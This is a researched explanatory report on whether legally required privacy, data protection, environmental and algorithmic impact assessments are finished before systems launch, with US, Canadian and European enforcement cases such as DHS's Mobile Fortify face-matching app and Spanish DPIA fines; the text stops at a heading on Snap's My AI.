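# Do mandated impact assessments come before deployment, and what enforces the timing?

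## What does it mean for an assessment to come first?

An impact assessment is a written study of the likely effects of a planned system or project, which a law or policy requires an organisation to make. An early example is the environmental study required by the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). Legislators have since extended the idea to government databases, to personal data in general and to software that helps to make decisions about people. The organisation must usually finish the study before a specified event, because a plan is much easier to change on paper than after a contract is signed or construction has begun. Whether organisations do finish in time, and what makes them do so, also matters for newer proposals that developers assess frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, before releasing them.

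### Four kinds of assessment

A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is a study of how a system collects, uses and protects personal information. Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires US federal agencies to conduct them. The agency's chief information officer, or an equivalent official, reviews the PIA, and the agency then publishes it "if practicable". If the agency requests funding for the system, it also sends a copy to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. *OMB Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act* (Bolten, 2003) added that the reviewing official must approve the PIA and must be neither the person buying the system nor the person who conducted the assessment.

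The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is the European counterpart of the PIA and applies to companies as well as public bodies. Article 35 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to carry out a DPIA whenever the planned use is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The controller must seek advice from its data protection officer if it has one. Article 35 does not require the controller to publish the DPIA, and the controller routinely sends it to the regulator only when it cannot reduce a high risk.

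An environmental impact statement (EIS) is much longer, at up to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, not counting appendices. Under the U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), a federal agency issues one when it proposes an action with a reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the environment. Such actions can include funding or licensing someone else's project. The project's sponsor may write the statement under the agency's supervision. Other agencies with relevant expertise comment on it, and the public can read it. If the effects are smaller or unknown, the agency writes a shorter environmental assessment. It can skip both documents for whole classes of routine action.

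An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) studies the risks an automated or AI system poses to the people it affects. Canada's federal version is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the answers into an impact level, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high). The department that wants the system answers the questions itself and publishes the result. The impact level determines whether anyone must then approve the system.

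### Trigger points

Each of the four regimes has a different trigger point, the event before which the assessment must be finished. Section 208 requires the PIA before an agency starts "developing or procuring" the technology. GDPR requires the DPIA "prior to the processing", and processing covers almost anything an organisation can do with personal data, including collecting and storing it. In Canada, the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete the AIA and release its results before production, meaning live use.

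NEPA ties the study to the agency's decision. The agency must include the EIS in its recommendation or report on the proposal, and the EIS must accompany the proposal through the agency's review, which can happen years before construction begins. NEPA also gives agencies two years to complete an EIS, but this deadline limits how long the study may take, not when the project may begin. A Federal Register (2026) notice of 8 January dealt with the removal of the government-wide NEPA regulations, and several agencies have replaced most or all of their own regulations with non-binding guidance, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed a permitting law that CBS News, in *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026), described as the biggest overhaul of the permitting process in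 decades. The statutory wording given here is as of July 2025, before the new law.

In this invented example, a city wants a face-matching tool, which compares faces on street cameras with photographs of wanted people. Staff float the idea in January. The council votes for it in March and signs a contract in April. In June the vendor tries the software on recorded footage of real passers-by, and nobody acts on the matches. A pilot begins in September at one railway station, where police officers stop the people the tool flags. The city launches the tool on all its cameras the following January and extends it to schools that summer.

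In this example, only a European city would have to do a DPIA. The American and Canadian rules apply to federal bodies, and software would seldom need an EIS. But we can still apply all four trigger points to the same calendar.

| City finishes its assessment in | Section 208: developing or procuring | NEPA: the decision | GDPR: processing | Canada: production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, before the vote | On time | On time | On time | On time |
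| May, after the contract | Late | Late | On time | On time |
| August, after the test on footage | Late | Late | Late | On time |
| October, during the pilot | Late | Late | Late | Late |

The result in the August row depends on what counts as a test. Footage of real passers-by is personal data, so the vendor was already processing personal data in June. If that use was risky enough to need a DPIA, an August DPIA is late. It would have been on time if the vendor had tested with computer-generated faces. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, by contrast, a system in a test environment is outside the directive as long as nobody uses its results in decisions about real clients, while a pilot whose outputs contribute to such decisions is already production. The guide also lists facial recognition that picks out people for additional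 scrutiny among the uses the directive covers. The September pilot therefore triggers the Canadian duty. A city that finished its assessment in October could truthfully say that it had assessed the tool before the official launch, but it would still be late under all four rules.

The extension to schools raises the question of timing again, because the assessment that was on time in February covered adults on the street. GDPR requires the controller to review its processing against the DPIA at least when the risk changes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *E-Government Act of 2002* summary, the PIA duty also applies to substantial changes in existing technology, and Bolten asked for a new or updated PIA wherever a change to a system creates new privacy risks. In Canada, a change in the population a system affects can be enough to require a new AIA. A single system can therefore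 have one assessment that was on time and another that is missing, and anyone counting systems has to decide how to score it.

Small changes in wording also move a trigger point. The 2021 text of Canada's directive required only that departments complete the AIA before production, and a separate clause required them to release the results. The 2023 version required release before production as well. A November 2024 draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed requiring two more steps before production, which were approval of the AIA and sending the Treasury Board Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive. A department that completed its AIA in March, went live in April and published the results in May would have complied with the 2021 wording but not the 2023 wording.

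### Early enough to matter

An assessment can meet its legal deadline and still come too late to be useful. The required contents of these documents only make sense while the main, hard-to-reverse choices are still open: whether to have the system at all, which design or supplier to use, and what data to collect. An EIS must compare a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing. A DPIA must judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. A PIA, under the OMB guidance, must identify the choices the agency made as a result of performing it. The face-matching city could finish a DPIA in May and satisfy Article 35, but by then it will have a contract, and the section on alternatives will probably defend the vendor it has already picked.

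Four outcomes are therefore worth separating, whatever the law in question:

- The organisation finishes the assessment before the main choices.
- It finishes after the main choices but before launch.
- It finishes after launch, which makes the document a retrospective assessment.
- It never makes one.

Here, "launch" means the first use whose results affect real people, so the city's September pilot counts as a launch, whatever the city calls it. For a railway or dam, the equivalent is the start of construction.

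A very early assessment is based on less information. The instructions for Canada's AIA tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question, so an AIA made on the first day of design, with many unknowns, will tend to understate the impact. Canada addresses this by requiring two rounds, one at the beginning of the design phase and another before production, with the second published as the final result. Bolten similarly held that agencies should start a PIA when they begin to develop a system, cover what they know at that stage, and expect to update the document before deployment. If a department publishes only its second AIA, researchers can't tell from its date whether there was a first.

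### A duty to study and a duty to obtain approval

A law can require an organisation to study a project's impacts without requiring it to get permission to proceed. NEPA is the clearest example. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), Justice Kavanaugh called the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". An agency whose EIS describes serious environmental damage may still conclude that the project's benefits outweigh it.

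Both duties applied in that case. Seven Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. A separate statute forbids new railway lines without the approval of the Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, and NEPA required the Board to prepare an EIS for that decision. The Board published the final EIS, of more than 3,600 pages, in August 2021 and approved the line that December, so the assessment did come first. The litigation was about the contents of the EIS. An appeals court found that the Board had not adequately examined the extra drilling and refining that the railway might bring, and set aside both the EIS and the approval. When the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in May 2025, construction had still not begun. The Court added that even a deficient EIS does not necessarily require a court to undo the approval, unless there is reason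 to think that the agency might have refused the project with a fuller one. That passage concerns a flawed EIS, though, and an agency that prepared none would be in a different position.

The other regimes differ in how much approval they require beyond the study itself. An official must sign the PIA, but the signature approves only the document, and section 208 gives nobody a separate power to refuse the system. Under GDPR, most controllers can finish a DPIA and start processing. If a high risk remains, they must first consult the regulator, which has up to eight weeks to give written advice, plus six more for complex cases. The regulator can also use its other powers, including a ban on the processing. National law may also require prior authorisation for tasks in the public interest, which could well include a city's use of a policing tool. In Canada, under the 2023 directive, systems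 at levels I and II need no approval to operate. Level III systems need approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official, and level IV systems need it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

Approval matters for timing because it can create a gate, a step that a project cannot pass without the assessment because someone else withholds money, permission or access. If the only duty is to study, a project team can skip the study and there may be nobody whose job is to notice. But a gate does not ensure that the assessment happens early. If the approver first looks at a system just before it goes into production, the vendor and the design are already fixed, and refusal means throwing the work away.

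### Counting the assessments that do not exist

The compliance rate is the number of systems with a timely assessment divided by the number that should have had one. The second number, which includes systems that nobody recorded, is usually missing.

An agency can overstate its rate of timely assessments if its list of systems is incomplete, because its privacy office cannot report a missing assessment for a system it does not know about. Suppose an agency lists 100 systems, has timely assessments for 80 of them, and reports a rate of 80 per cent. If it also runs 60 unlisted systems, none of them assessed, the true rate is 80 out of 160, or 50 per cent. For *Privacy* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, surveyed 24 agencies and interviewed outside experts about privacy impact assessments (PIAs). The limits they identified included that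 privacy offices did not know of every agency system holding personal data, and that staff did not always begin PIAs early enough to affect decisions.

Even with a complete list of systems, an outsider often could not tell whether a system without an assessment breaks the law. Controllers judge, at least at first, whether their own processing is high-risk, and US federal agencies judge whether their actions have significant effects or fall under an exclusion. US national security systems are exempt from section 208, and Canada's directive excludes systems that departments developed or procured before April 2020 and have not significantly modified since. An assessment may also exist without being public, since agencies may withhold a PIA for security reasons and controllers may leave a DPIA unpublished.

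The available evidence comes mostly from audits, fines and public registers, and none of these is a random sample. Auditors tend to choose programmes that already look troubled. Regulators open many of their cases after a complaint or a breach, and fines for missing DPIAs record only failures, so they can't show how many controllers complied. Public registers are biased in the other direction, because only organisations that made assessments can publish them. The most trustworthy figure would come from an auditor who drew systems at random from a complete inventory and compared the date each assessment was completed with the date the system was first used on real people. Any other percentage means little unless the reader knows which systems the investigator started from.

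## Do privacy impact assessments precede government systems?

Most large US federal agencies say they do not always start PIAs early enough to influence the systems they are building. GAO surveyed 24 agencies, including every cabinet department, for its 2022 report. Audits and press investigations have also found individual cases, mostly in law enforcement, in which an agency used a system for months or years without a PIA of its own.

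### What 24 agencies told GAO

GAO's staff first interviewed privacy specialists at other federal agencies, researchers and advocacy groups to identify possible benefits and limitations of PIAs. They then asked the 24 agencies which of these they had experienced, and why.

Six agencies said they always start PIAs early enough to affect decisions about a system's design. The other 18 said they sometimes do. One agency acknowledged that it frequently does the PIA when the system is mostly or wholly complete. Another usually starts at least 90 days before the system receives its authorisation to operate, but makes exceptions when staff need a system sooner. The outside specialists told GAO that agencies quite often begin a PIA after making the significant decisions, and that the document then generally describes the programme as it stands.

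Twelve agencies said that their privacy office was only sometimes aware of every system that needed a PIA, and one said that it never was. Five said that some technology bypasses the steps that normally trigger a PIA, such as the authorisation to operate. Their examples were cloud services and existing software that staff put to a new use. Officials at the Department of Transportation said that some programme offices went ahead without knowing about the privacy requirements until a colleague sent them to the privacy officer.

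Again, twelve agencies could only sometimes hold staff to account for starting a PIA on time, and one never could. Agencies cited privacy offices with little influence, policies with no means of enforcement, and programme staff who saw no value in PIAs. Half of the 24 agencies had also given the top privacy post to their chief information officer or deputy chief information officer, who have many other duties. The specialists described systems with significant effects on privacy that had run for years with an inaccurate PIA or none.

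Twenty of the 24 agencies nevertheless said that PIAs generally help with system design, and 22 said that they help manage privacy risks. (GAO counted an agency in these totals if it reported either significant benefits or benefits that outweighed the limitations.) Thirteen said that involving the privacy office early makes a PIA more likely to affect the design, and nine said that starting early helps avoid delays and extra cost later.

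At least 14 agencies must have told GAO both that PIAs help with design and that they only sometimes start them in time. Both can be true, since a PIA can improve one project and start too late to help the next. But the overlap suggests that agencies are forgoing a benefit they believe in.

### Limits of self-reports

GAO's figure of six out of 24 counts agencies rather than systems, so it is not a compliance rate of 25 per cent. The National Science Foundation has the same weight as the Department of Defense, and an agency that is on time for nine systems in ten would answer "sometimes", as would one that is on time for one in ten. GAO also asked when agencies start PIAs, and a PIA that begins early can still finish after launch. Even an answer of "always" does not establish that an agency obeys the law, because section 208 required the PIA before development began. A PIA started halfway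 through development may well improve the design, but it does not meet that requirement.

The officials had reasons both to understate and to overstate their problems. Admitting to late PIAs reflects badly on a privacy office, but an office that wants more staff and authority has some reason to emphasize its difficulties, and 21 of the 24 agencies named insufficient resources as a challenge. The admissions of late PIAs are probably the more reliable part of the survey, because an agency has little to gain from inventing a failure to follow the law.

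An agency that believes it knows of every system may be wrong. GAO found a similar problem in June 2021, when it reviewed face recognition in federal law enforcement. Thirteen of 14 agencies did not know which state, company or other outside systems their employees were using, so they had not fully assessed the privacy risks.

The finding on design also rests on agencies' opinions. One agency told GAO that completing a PIA forces a more thorough examination of the system, and others made similar general remarks, but GAO's examples include no named system that an agency redesigned because of a PIA. To test the claim, an auditor would need the system's design from before and after the PIA.

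GAO recommended that OMB help agencies share good practice on PIAs. On its page for the report, GAO lists the recommendation as open and notes that OMB had sent no evidence of action by March 2024.

### Phone-location data at Homeland Security

Unlike the survey, an audit can establish whether an approved PIA existed when an agency bought a particular product. Several of the clearest American examples come from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Three of its agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the Secret Service, bought what the department calls commercial telemetry data. This is location data that companies gather from people's phones and sell, and it lets investigators see where a phone has been without a warrant.

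In September 2023, the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reported in audit OIG-23-61 that all three agencies had broken the department's privacy policies and the E-Government Act by buying the data without an approved PIA (DHS OIG, 2023). The auditors identified nine contracts, covering two databases, from fiscal years 2019 and 2020. The audit followed an October 2020 request from four senators to investigate CBP's purchases.

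One of the audit's eight recommendations was that ICE stop using the data until it had completed and approved PIAs. ICE refused. According to FedScoop's *ICE pursuing privacy approvals related to controversial phone location data*, the department argued that the data was "an important mission contributor" to ICE's investigations because it could fill gaps in knowledge and produce leads. The department added that ICE was finalising a draft PIA and taking steps to reduce the privacy risks in the meantime.

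Under this defence, an agency can complete a PIA after the operation it covers has begun. Stopping certainly causes problems once investigators rely on a tool, but ICE would have avoided them by doing the PIA before signing the contracts. Section 208 makes no exception for tools that turn out to be useful. But an inspector general can only recommend, and people outside the government could do little short of suing to make ICE wait.

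ICE later changed its position, telling FedScoop in January 2024 that it had stopped using the data and was complying with the recommendation. It said later that it had received no new requests for the data since December 2022, some nine months before the audit came out, so something other than the recommendation may have ended the practice. ICE had meanwhile sent a PIA to the department's privacy office for review, and it planned to write procedures for using the data once the PIA was final.

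CBP issued its privacy review on 12 August 2024, after its last contracts for the technology had expired in September 2023. A small group of its staff had begun evaluating the technology in 2018, overseen by its privacy office and lawyers. In a letter to the inspector general, Senator Ron Wyden and dozens of other members of Congress also disputed the review's claim that CBP used only platforms whose suppliers had verified people's consent to the sale of their data. They called this false (Wyden, 2026) because the Federal Trade Commission had determined that Venntel, a broker that sold to both CBP and ICE, was selling location data that companies had collected without consent. If CBP had done the review before its first contract, it could have examined consent while it was still free to choose another supplier or none.

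ICE has since gone back to buying location data. 404 Media's *ICE to Buy Tool that Tracks Locations* described documents in which ICE planned to do so. In 2025 ICE awarded the surveillance company Penlink a contract without competition, and Wyden cited press reports that the contract included licences for Webloc, a location-tracking product. ICE agreed to brief his office on 10 February 2026, then cancelled the day before without explanation.

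The DHS inspector general's online tracker still lists the recommendation to ICE as open, with no date for that status. An open recommendation normally means the inspector general has not yet accepted that the agency has done what was asked. A second recommendation, for a department-wide policy on this kind of data, was also open when the lawmakers wrote in March 2026.

The phone-location case followed a similar one at ICE. In February 2023 the inspector general reported in audit OIG-23-17 that ICE's investigators had used cell-site simulators without the approved PIA that the law and the department's own policy required. These devices imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to them and reveal their locations. An audit of November 2020, OIG-21-06, had already concluded that the DHS Privacy Office needed to improve its oversight of programmes across the department. DHS officials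 told GAO for the 2022 report that 35 per cent of the office's positions were vacant.

### Face recognition at the FBI

Late PIAs for police face recognition go back more than a decade. In May 2016 GAO reported on two FBI operations (GAO-16-267), one of which was a database of photographs, mostly mugshots, that the FBI and some state police could search with a picture of an unknown person. The FBI published a PIA for the database in 2008 and began a pilot of the face searches in 2011. It made significant changes to the system but did not publish a new PIA until September 2015, several months after the system went into full operation.

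The other operation was FACE Services, a unit that runs searches for FBI investigators in the Bureau's own database and those of other agencies, including some states' driving-licence photographs. The unit started work in 2011, and its PIA followed in May 2015.

Both delays lasted about four years, but a count of missing PIAs would include only FACE Services, which had none during that time. The photograph database had a PIA from 2008, but it predated the changes that mattered most to the people in the database.

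### Mobile Fortify

The same question about older PIAs has come up with Mobile Fortify, a smartphone app that CBP developed and that ICE agents also use. An agent photographs someone, and the app sends the picture to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, a face-matching system. If there is no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search those instead. The government databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

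DHS begins its privacy review of a new system with a privacy threshold analysis, a preliminary document that determines whether the system needs a full PIA. In this case the threshold analysis came before launch and the other steps did not:

- February 2025: CBP and ICE complete the threshold analysis. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarises it. People cannot decline a scan, agents may scan anyone regardless of citizenship or immigration status, and the government will keep the images for 15 years, including those that match no record.
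- May 2025: Both agencies begin using the app, by the department's own later account.
- 26 June 2025: The news site 404 Media reveals the app's existence from a leaked ICE email.
- 11 September 2025: Nine Democratic senators urge ICE to stop using it.
- 24 September 2025: A version for local police officers who work with ICE goes live.
- November 2025: A coalition of advocacy groups objects that ICE has made no PIA specifically for Mobile Fortify. As EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, points out in the coalition's letter, the threshold analysis itself indicates that the app requires one.
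- January 2026: DHS lists the app in its public inventory of AI systems, with ICE's AI impact assessment still unfinished.
- 3 April 2026: The deadline passes for agencies to put safeguards on high-impact AI or stop using it. DHS publishes no update.
- June 2026: A threshold analysis for the local-police version becomes public.
- July 2026: DHS publishes a revised inventory.

The January inventory concerned a duty separate from the PIA. OMB had directed agencies to apply minimum safeguards, including an AI impact assessment, to high-impact AI. This means, roughly, AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. DHS classified Mobile Fortify as high-impact. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that ICE had not yet identified the app's potential impacts, finished its plans for monitoring harm,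 or set up a way for people to contest a result. By then, agents had been using the app for about eight months. In early February, WIRED magazine put the number of field uses at 100,000.

Lawmakers had asked whether ICE tested the app before deploying it. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, DHS said that ICE does not own the AI models behind the app and did not train, test or evaluate them. CBP or a supplier may have tested them, but ICE, whose officers were stopping people in the street, had not itself checked how often the app would name the wrong person.

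#### The department's position

In its *AI Use Case Inventory*, DHS says officers must confirm identities in the field with limited information and several disconnected systems. It expects the app to make this faster and more efficient.

The department explains the missing PIA most fully in the threshold analysis for the local-police version, which Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* describes. According to the analysis, the system needs a PIA, but existing ones cover it, including those for the Traveler Verification Service, CBP's Automated Targeting System and ICE's enforcement database. ICE's privacy office marked the analysis "sufficient currently".

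This argument has some merit, because the app relies on databases and matching software that the department had already assessed. A new PIA for every new way into the same database would add a lot of paperwork and perhaps little analysis. But the setting has changed. CBP had previously used this kind of identity check mainly at ports of entry, where travellers expect an inspection. Mobile Fortify is used on people in the street, including citizens, who cannot refuse. The OMB guidance calls for a new or updated PIA when there are new privacy risks, and it is hard to see how this change would create none. Three older PIAs can describe where the photographs go, but the decision to scan people in public most needed an assessment before launch.

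An official who accepts the department's view would therefore count Mobile Fortify as having a PIA, but the coalition would not.

#### Changes to the privacy review

DHS was changing its privacy review process while Mobile Fortify went through it. Records that WIRED obtained, as summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, indicate that DHS approved the app after dismantling its centralised privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on face recognition. If so, the app went through a weaker check than it would have faced a year or two earlier.

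DHS has since directed staff to label threshold analyses, the first step of the review, as drafts and withhold them from the public, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts exempt from disclosure*. The department had previously released such documents, sometimes with redactions. In March 2026 WIRED reported that DHS had removed several career officials at CBP who questioned whether the orders were legal. 404 Media obtained the February 2025 analysis of Mobile Fortify through a freedom-of-information request. Under the new policy DHS would refuse that request, and outsiders would struggle to learn that DHS staff had thought a PIA necessary.

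#### After the deadline

OMB instructed agencies to safely discontinue any high-impact AI that lacked the minimum safeguards at the April 2026 deadline. FedScoop reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that Mobile Fortify was still in use at that point. DHS had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, although agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

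Meanwhile, the app's reach was growing. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes the department's plans to issue it to local forces. More than 1,000 state and local agencies have agreements with ICE that could make them eligible, and it is unclear how their officers would be trained or whether anyone could challenge a mistaken match.

DHS filled in most of the missing entries on safeguards for its high-impact systems when it revised its inventory in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). FedScoop did not report whether ICE had completed the assessment for Mobile Fortify. If ICE has completed it, it did so after deployment, since the assessment was still unfinished eight months after agents started using the app.

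The revised inventory also shows why researchers should treat an agency's launch dates with caution. In January, DHS listed an ICE translation tool as not yet deployed, but in July it gave the tool a start date of June 2025. Anyone relying on the January version would have thought the tool could still be assessed before deployment, when it was already in use. ICE also moved a tool for reading licence plates back to "pilot", although DHS had said that it became operational in September 2025. ICE gave no reason for the change and deleted the entries on safeguards. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum requirements, so the new label could exempt the tool even if officers use it as before.

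### Spyware and phone extraction in Canada

Canadian federal bodies have missed PIAs in much the same way. In 2022 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, told a House of Commons committee that it had used spyware, which it calls on-device investigative tools, in 32 investigations since 2017. The tools, which officers install covertly on a suspect's phone or computer, can collect messages and switch on the camera or microphone. The RCMP did not begin a PIA until 2021, and the federal Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, testified that his office had learned of the tools from the media.

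The RCMP said it used the spyware only in serious cases and with a judge's authorisation. In Canada, a Treasury Board directive requires PIAs, but the Privacy Act does not. In its November 2022 report, the committee still recommended that Parliament add the requirement to the Act. Federal bodies would have to complete a PIA before using high-risk tools to collect personal information, and submit it to the commissioner.

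A year later Radio-Canada, the French-language public broadcaster, reported that 13 federal departments and agencies, including the fisheries department and the broadcasting regulator, had acquired tools for extracting data from phones and computers and had not done the PIAs that the directive requires for their use. Several responded that they used the tools under warrants or on government-owned devices. Those conditions limit how an agency uses a tool, but they serve a different purpose from a PIA. A judge who grants a warrant decides whether officers may search a particular phone, not whether the department should own the tool, how long it should keep the extracted data, or who else may see it.

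## Do data protection impact assessments precede processing in Europe?

GDPR has required data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) since May 2018, but European regulators usually learn whether a controller did one properly only after the system is running. Two surveys of the EU's own institutions cover the number and quality of DPIAs, but neither shows how often they are done on time, in those institutions or across Europe. In the individual cases, controllers launched with no DPIA or with one that the regulator later judged inadequate, and any penalty came one to four years after launch.

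### From screening to consultation

The controller first decides whether it needs a DPIA. Article 35 names three types of processing that always need one: automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive or criminal-record data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National regulators publish lists of further examples. For everything else, European guidance lists nine criteria, such as new technology, vulnerable people or combined datasets. Processing that meets two or more will usually need a DPIA.

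Controllers can get this screening wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates the EU's own institutions, gave an example in a survey report (EDPS, 2020). One institution screened a scheme for following up staff health during the COVID-19 pandemic and ticked only one warning sign, sensitive data. A second tick would have pointed to a full DPIA. The institution answered "no" on vulnerable people, although the scheme recorded the symptoms of household members, who could include children. It also answered "no" on whether the scheme might stop people from exercising a right or using a service, although staff with symptoms might have been unable to enter the building.

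A controller that needs a DPIA describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks to people and sets out measures to reduce them. Where appropriate, it also seeks the views of the people affected. The data protection officer gives advice but cannot veto the project.

Under Article 36, the controller must then consult the regulator only if the DPIA concludes that the remaining risk is high. The regulator has eight to 14 weeks to respond, and may pause this period while it waits for information. The law firm Matheson advises controllers to allow for the consultation period in their project timelines. A controller that rates the remaining risk as moderate avoids the wait, and the people who do the rating often work for the organisation that wants to launch.

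The European Union's GDPR allows a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach of either article. That is half the maximum for the most serious breaches. Short of a ban, regulators can also warn a controller about planned processing or order it to change processing that has begun. The UK has kept both articles since leaving the EU, with the Information Commissioner as the regulator.

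### Surveys of the EU's institutions

The EU's institutions follow a separate regulation with the same two duties. When the EDPS surveyed them in early 2020, about a year after that regulation took effect, most of the 40 that replied had not finished any DPIAs. Only four of 39 had finished more than two. Some had a valid reason, because processing that the EDPS had cleared under the previous rules had a grace period until the end of 2020.

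By 2024 the EU institutions had carried out 242 DPIAs. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) presented the results for 72 of them. Three institutions had each done more than 20, while 41 had done one or none. The survey covered administrative data and, according to the EDPS, left out the police and criminal justice work of bodies such as Europol, where some of the riskiest processing probably takes place.

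An institution with no DPIAs has not necessarily broken the law. A small agency that runs a payroll and a website may have no high-risk processing. But only 12 of the 72 institutions said they routinely screen every new use of personal data, so many of the others may not know whether they are required to do a DPIA.

For the survey, the EDPS asked each institution for its last two DPIAs on which it had decided not to consult the EDPS, or the last ten from the three largest institutions, and received 79. In 37 of them, the institution had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights and freedoms. Many relied too much on information security, which concerns leaks and hacking, and overlooked the harm a system can do when it works as planned. Only 45 recorded any input from the data protection officer, and three recorded that the institution had consulted representatives of the people affected.

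These findings also cast doubt on the consultation step. Several institutions said they had never formally consulted the EDPS because their safeguards always reduced the risk to an acceptable level. García Sánchez said that the EDPS had not expected many consultations, but "definitely more than the ones received". Every DPIA in the sample had led to a decision not to consult. That decision depends on how much risk remains for people, which the institution had not properly assessed in nearly half the sample. Those DPIAs are therefore poor evidence that the projects were harmless, though some may well have been.

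Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, also wrote in its annual report, *Memoria 2021*, that it had often found DPIAs that aimed only at formal compliance and did not address the risks to people's rights.

García Sánchez did not compare the dates of the DPIAs with the dates on which processing began. In the 2020 report, one institution explained that it had done a DPIA because an outside company, chosen through a tender, had developed its platform, and it wanted to demonstrate that the company complied with data protection rules. That DPIA came after the institution had chosen its supplier, though it may have come before any processing and so have been on time.

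### Missing and inadequate assessments

The table gives six cases. In three, the controller launched with no DPIA, and in the other three it had a document that the regulator considered too weak to satisfy Article 35.

| Controller and system | Use began | DPIA | Regulator's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Card Services, online identity checks | 2019 | Missing | €150,000 fine, 2023 |
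| England's Test and Trace | May 2020 | Missing | No fine |
| Chelmer Valley High School, face recognition in the canteen | March 2023 | Missing | Reprimand, July 2024 |
| GSMA, identity checks at a trade fair | 2021 | Inadequate | €200,000 fine, March 2023 |
| Home Office, GPS tagging of migrants | June 2022 | Inadequate | Enforcement notice and warning, March 2024 |
| FC Barcelona, members' census | 2023 | Inadequate | €500,000 fine, December 2025 |

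International Card Services, a Dutch credit card company, checked the identities of about 1.5 million customers online, using photographs of them and copies of their identity documents. The Dutch regulator fined it about €150,000, or ten cents per customer, for starting the checks without a DPIA.

Test and Trace, the programme for finding people who had been in contact with someone infected with COVID-19, launched on 28 May 2020. That July, after the campaign organisation Open Rights Group threatened to sue, the government conceded that no DPIA covered the programme as a whole. Ministers defended the speed of the launch, and a delay of several weeks could have led to more deaths. But the programme asked people for their health details and the names of their contacts, and GDPR does not require a DPIA to be long. A short one in May, revised every few weeks, would have met the duty without delaying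 the launch for long.

Chelmer Valley, a secondary school in Essex, replaced fingerprint payments in its canteen with face recognition. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reprimanded it 16 months later for not doing a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) first. The school had also asked parents to opt out if they objected, which is not valid consent. A reprimand carries no financial penalty, and since 2022 the ICO has mostly avoided fining public bodies, reasoning that the money would come out of public services.

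FC Barcelona used face and voice recognition to let members confirm their details remotely. The AEPD found that the club had not carried out an adequate DPIA before deploying the two systems, according to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. The online news outlet PPC Land reports that the campaign involved roughly 143,000 members and that the AEPD dropped a separate charge about the use of sensitive data. The whole fine therefore concerned the DPIA. The sports law publication IUSPORT dates the decision to 18 December 2025.

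GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade body, offered automated face checks to people entering its Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. It had a data protection impact assessment, but TechRadar's *MWC organizers fined over GDPR biometric security concerns* reports that the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, found that the document was "merely nominal" and neglected the substance of the processing and its risks. The AEPD notified GSMA of a fine on 24 March 2023, about 21 months after the event.

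In a pilot scheme, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, fitted ankle tags to as many as 600 people who had arrived by irregular routes and tracked their location around the clock. It had written a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that it had not properly assessed how intrusive constant tracking was or how it could affect vulnerable people. The ICO had been raising concerns since August 2022, but it issued its formal notice in March 2024, after the pilot had ended in December 2023. The notice required the Home Office to correct its policies and the information it gave people about the data it still held. The ICO also warned that any future tagging on the same basis would be unlawful.

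The regulators did not count the last three cases as compliant, because Article 35 sets minimum contents for a DPIA and a controller that has not met them has not done one. A researcher who checked only whether a document existed before launch might count these cases as successes. A missing DPIA is easier to prove than an inadequate one, since the regulator need only ask for it. Proving inadequacy takes a long argument about how much analysis was enough, and the controller keeps operating in the meantime unless the regulator intervenes.

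The AEPD imposed the largest of these Spanish fines in November 2025 on Aena, which runs Spain's main airports, over a programme that let passengers board using face recognition. Aena (2025) responded that the AEPD was punishing it for an alleged breach of a formal obligation, that the sanction was disproportionate and that it would go to court. According to Spain in English (2025), it also pointed out that passengers had volunteered and that nobody had detected any data breach. Those facts are relevant to how much harm the programme did, but they do not settle whether an airport needs to scan faces when staff can check passports, which is the central question of a DPIA.

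### Snap's My AI

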